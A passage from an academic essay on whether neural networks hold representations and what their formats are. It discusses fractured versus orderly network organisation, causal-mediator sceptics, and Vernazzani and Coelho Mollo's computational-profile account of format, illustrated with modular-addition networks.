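*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, without setting out to make a skull. The researchers then trained a second network in the ordinary way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures are almost identical.

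Plotting a single unit's activation at every pixel shows what that unit contributes. In the bred network, many units show orderly patterns, such as left-right symmetry, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and changing a weight tends to distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. They hypothesise that large models may have it too, but their direct evidence comes from a few images and very small networks.

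The comparison suggests that we can't infer orderly representations from good outputs, but it supports the idea that format matters. Both networks would pass the same test of drawing a skull, but we can predict the effect of changing a weight only from their internal organisation.

According to *Use and usability* (2026), some philosophers count a state as a representation only if the system uses it in behaviour, whereas computer scientists want representations that are useful for a task or a range of tasks. Both networks use their internal states to draw the skull. But the bred network's states are also usable for drawing a skull with a different expression, and the trained network's states mostly aren't.

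### Causes without representations

A sceptic could accept all of these experiments and still deny that the networks represent anything. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey take a similar view of neurons in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*. They accept representations at higher levels of analysis, but argue that reliable responses to particular stimuli, which are usually cited as evidence for neural representations, are not evidence for them. Their main target is a 2024 account by Pohl and colleagues that draws on information theory. As Sprevak and Fallon explain, Krakauer and Ramsey think we can explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a causal mediator, a link in the chain from stimulus to behaviour.

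This is partly right about the addition networks. If removing a frequency ruins the answers, that frequency is a causal mediator, and we can say so without using the word "representation". Knowing that it is a mediator is not enough to predict that GPT-J's mistakes will cluster at ten, but we can add that the mediating states lie on dials with certain periods. That claim describes the vehicles and the operations on them, so most of the predictions in this section come from format and depend little on content.

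Content is harder to leave out when explaining success. The clock network gets new pairs right because its task is to add remainders, and rotations combine the same way remainders do. With the same dials and multiplications, it would fail at a task with a different structure. Someone who describes only the chain of causes can list the correct answers but leaves out why they are correct. Krakauer and Ramsey could reply that this is a mathematical fact about the mechanism, and that calling it representation adds nothing to the explanation.

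They also propose a stricter standard of evidence, which depends on how higher-level operations use a state. The dials meet it better than most of the colour results did, because the network's output depends on comparing the point for the sum with the point for each possible answer.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests that the two ways of talking need not compete. He thinks representational talk lets scientists project the structure of one domain onto another. One of his examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of the Moon's uneven motion, so they know which part of the mechanism has to match which part of the model, whether or not the device really represents the Moon in a philosopher's sense. Likewise, anyone who thinks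 of a vector as "five o'clock" can work out what its causes and effects ought to be. Richmond's account explains why the talk is useful to researchers but leaves open whether the network has contents of its own.

Nina Poth and Annika Schuster raise a different doubt. According to Sprevak and Fallon, they argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling over semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. This is a good reason not to infer much from the word alone, since a vector that a programmer calls a representation may have no role that a philosopher would recognise. But some states in a network could still satisfy the stricter concept. The network uses the dials, and they can be wrong, since a researcher who moves the point for the sum makes the network give an incorrect answer. The case for semantic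 content is the weakest of the three, because the 113 or 59 symbols that the modular networks handle have no connection to anything outside the exercise.

### Formats as constraints on computation

If the clock and the pizza differ in format, we need a definition of format that distinguishes them. The names "analogue" and "structural" don't, since both networks place numbers on circles in order and use the relations between the points. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo give a definition that does in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*. They identify a format with a computational profile, which consists of inner and outer constraints. Inner constraints limit the values a vehicle can take. Outer constraints are the limits that one vehicle's value places on the values of others.

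They compare vehicles to the limbs of an action figure. One toy's arm may stop at any angle while another's clicks between three positions. These arms have different inner constraints. If moving one leg also moves the other, that is an outer constraint. A difference counts only if the system is sensitive to it.

The clock and pizza networks have similar profiles at their inputs. In both, a number can occupy only certain points on each dial, and its place on one dial fixes its place on the others. The profiles differ at the next step, where the clock's combined point is always the same distance from the centre, while the pizza's midpoint can be at many distances. Every direction stands for a different sum in the clock, but the pizza treats opposite directions as equivalent. These differences in the available values explain why only the pizza has trouble with numbers opposite each other on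 a dial.

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo don't base formats on likeness to pictures, sentences or maps. Place cells, the standard example of a map in the brain, activate one another with a certain probability, unlike the marks on a map. There is also evidence that the same system handles "distances" between non-spatial concepts. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore prefer to call its format a partially connected stochastic array, which is clumsier than "map" but explains why the system suits so many tasks.

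Comparisons with public representations can still suggest hypotheses. Female baboons track how families rank against each other and how members rank within each family, and the philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed that they represent this hierarchy in something like a tree diagram. Moving a family in such a diagram changes all its members' relations to other families at once, whereas a list of sentences would need many separate corrections. The tree would also explain why baboons don't show the wider abilities that a language-like format would provide. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo consider this a first sketch, which researchers should replace as they learn more about the computations.

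The account does not replace the four kinds, because three of them ("nominal", "analogue" and "structural") concern how vehicles map to contents. Theories of format, they explain, focus on contents, on vehicles, or on this mapping, and theirs focuses on vehicles. Suppose someone assigns twelve ships to the hours of a dial at random. The dial permits the same rotations as before, so it has the same format on their account, but a rotation from one ship to another now stands for nothing. Changing only the mapping has changed the kind of representation.

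So the account revises the four kinds, which no longer form a list of formats. "Analogue" and "structural" instead describe how a format with a certain profile relates to what it represents, and many profiles can fit each name. The account also avoids one of Artiga's doubts, because a format can explain what a system does with its vehicles whether or not a correspondence explains why those vehicles represent anything.

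"Virtual" is not a format on this account either, since profiles are independent of the physical medium. But Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo also write that the vehicles in an electronic computer are ultimately voltage ranges. Taken strictly, that would give every network on a digital chip the same two-valued format, so the clock and the pizza would no longer differ in format. Their account works for trained networks only if activation vectors count as vehicles in their own right, as the notion of a virtual vehicle allows.
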